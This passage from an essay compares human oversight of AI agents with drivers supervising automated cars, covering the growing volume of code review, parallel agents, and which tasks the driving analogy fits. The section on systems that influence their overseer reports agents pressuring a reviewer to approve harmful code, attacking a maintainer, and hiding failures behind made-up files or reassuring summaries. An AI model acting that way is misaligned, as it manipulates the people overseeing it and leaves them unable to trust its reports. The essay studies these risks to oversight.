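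One remedy is to choose a more competent overseer. Amazon has reportedly required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI, according to the Financial Times column in The Straits Times. A senior engineer is more likely to recognise a fault, but the requirement adds work for the people whose time is scarcest.

This difference makes oversight harder, and the difficulty is likely to grow because better AI systems will take on more difficult work that fewer people can check. A stationary truck, by contrast, is no harder for a person to recognise when driving software improves. Bainbridge's complaint about asking operators to check a computer that decides better than they do therefore applies more fully to expert AI work than to cars.

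### One person, several agents

Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, but that person still watched only one car. The engineer at Nuro usually runs three or four agent sessions in parallel and checks on them when he needs to. A company can keep adding agents without adding anyone to review their work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents what happened at a mid-sized software company after its chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

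Its total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning that a human reviewer wrote a comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to the work:

| | Before | April 2026 |
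|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, with the earlier volume set to 100 | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

The company's staff therefore did much more reviewing than before, but the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed still rose about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, although the median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

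AI tools took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically.

The fall in human review caused no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Perhaps the automated reviewers were good enough, or the human reviews had not been catching much. But these measures could miss security flaws, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain over several years, so He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden decline.

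They also warn that the company was unusually favourable to AI. It set no limit on its developers' use of AI, and many of its projects were new. The growth in output is better read as an upper limit than as an industry average, and a company whose output grows more slowly would put less strain on its reviewers.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of public code for AI research, found a similar pattern among the heaviest users of agents. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. For people who ran fleets of agents, the share of pull requests that another person had reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Part of the gap between them and contributors overall, whose share was roughly 80% in early 2024, already existed before the researchers could detect any use of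 agents. Among other contributors, AI-written code received slightly less review, but that difference disappeared once the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

AI-written code can also take longer to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion. They found no increase in review rounds, so the delay may reflect longer queues or more discussion instead of more corrections. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when the code came from AI.

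Developers disagree about whether to keep human code review. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one side sees it as the bottleneck that stops companies from benefiting from AI, while the other wants people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Volume makes AI oversight harder and can cancel the advantage of having more time than a driver. A pull request can wait a week, but if 200 more arrive during that week, the reviewer still has to rush. The Financial Times column mentions an eight-month study at an American technology company where higher productivity came with mental fatigue, burnout and weaker decision-making. Managers can limit the number of agents to what their staff can review, a choice drivers don't have.

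### Systems that can influence their overseer

A car does not try to persuade its driver, even when the driver takes the wheel. The name "Autopilot" may give people the wrong idea, but a company chose that name.

An AI agent can use words to try to change its overseer's mind. In July 2026, an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing pressured a human reviewer to approve harmful code, and the reviewer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it cannot say how likely such behaviour is in ordinary use. Anthropic (2026) mentions another agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

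An agent can weaken oversight without pressuring anyone, by hiding its failures. A driver sees the road directly, but the user of an agent often relies on the agent's own report of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, such as by making up files or substituting another source for one they could not reach. A user who reads only the agent's summary has no way to notice these failures.

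Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make this worse. Suppose a tired overseer approves a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success and uses it to train the next version, the new system will produce more summaries like it. Over time, the system gets better at winning approval even if its work does not improve, and this can happen without anyone intending it. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not measure whether it is happening.

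An agent's ability to communicate also has benefits, because it can explain a plan or ask what the user meant. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such questions help an overseer who doesn't know where to look, provided the agent asks about the right things. On balance, though, this difference makes oversight harder, because the overseer has to consider whether the agent's account is meant to reassure them, a concern drivers never have about their view of the road.

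### The case that driving is a poor guide

The drivers in the Volvo experiments failed at a task that employers can often avoid giving to someone overseeing AI. They had to recognise a rare failure of the car and correct it within seconds, alone, with no way to pause. An employer can have an AI system hold its work until somebody approves it, or send the work to two reviewers, but neither option exists on the road. On this argument, a crash rate on a test track is almost no evidence about unhurried office work.

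Most current uses of agents also look less dangerous than driving. Few of their actions are irreversible. Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Software development accounted for nearly half of the calls, and programmers have long had tools for testing and reversing changes.

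People may also learn to supervise agents in ways that suit the work. The experienced Claude Code users who gave fewer individual approvals interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

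Better-designed requests may also help, since users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* urges care in drawing up common principles because the problems vary so much between fields.

The weakness of this case is that overseers may not take the opportunities it describes. People often interrupt an agent for reasons that have little to do with safety, and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are probably hardest to find. A company that could give its reviewers more time may also choose to have them supervise more agents instead.

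### The case that driving is an optimistic guide

A driver supervising a car has almost all the advantages an overseer could want. Drivers are licensed for the task, have a clear view that doesn't depend on what the car reports, and have only one machine to watch. They can usually see what they should do, and they may be killed if they don't do it. Yet 28% of the drivers in the later Volvo experiments hit the object, including many who were looking straight at it. A person who oversees an AI system without most of these advantages will probably do worse.

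The results from Claude Code support the same conclusion. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, although the two experiments differ too much to compare the rates directly.

The human weaknesses behind these failures are also familiar. At the 2025 expert seminar described by Langer and colleagues, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg reviewed research on people working with imperfect automation and argued that many of the "new" problems in overseeing AI "are not so new at all". If people supervising AI have the same tendencies to trust the system and overlook its mistakes, then volume, hidden errors and persuasion add to the difficulty.

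Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents the way they did with search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while they are under way. The other is that agents are changing faster than people can learn how they fail. This second reason is more convincing, because a driver who knows where their car tends to brake too late can watch for it, but a programmer's knowledge of an agent's weaknesses may be out of date after the next release.

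Still, some AI overseers have advantages that drivers lack, so the argument goes too far if it treats them all as worse off than drivers. A programmer reviewing a small change in familiar code has time, understands the subject, and can reverse the change later. Those benefits could easily outweigh the lack of physical danger. The argument works best when an overseer lacks the driver's advantages and has neither extra time nor the ability to undo mistakes.

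### Which tasks fit which case

Neither case covers AI work as a whole. The table sorts some common tasks by how they compare with supervising a car.

| AI task | Driving is | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting text or code for one reviewer who knows the subject | A poor guide, since this is easier | The work waits, and the reviewer can reject or reverse it |
| Work with a reliable automatic test, such as making a program use less memory | A poor guide, since this is easier | The overseer can check the result without watching the process |
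| An agent changing live systems while its user watches | A fairly close guide | A rare failure can do serious harm within seconds |
| Several agents whose work goes to a few reviewers | An optimistic guide | More work arrives than the reviewers can examine |
| Expert advice to someone outside the field | An optimistic guide | The overseer can't recognise a convincing mistake |
| Risk scores for thousands of people | An optimistic guide | The error may show only across many cases, or among people the system left out |

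The classification depends as much on how an organisation uses the system as on the technology. According to Vorwerck, Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, normally lets Claude Code run in auto mode but switches to checking each action by hand when it is working on live infrastructure.

A gradual change is easier to miss. A team may start with one agent and an experienced colleague who has plenty of time to review its code, and a year later have 20 agents and the same reviewer. Each pull request still needs approval and is still easy to reverse, so the safeguards appear unchanged. But the reviewer now has only a few minutes for each one, and may approve a fault that nobody discovers until other code depends on it.
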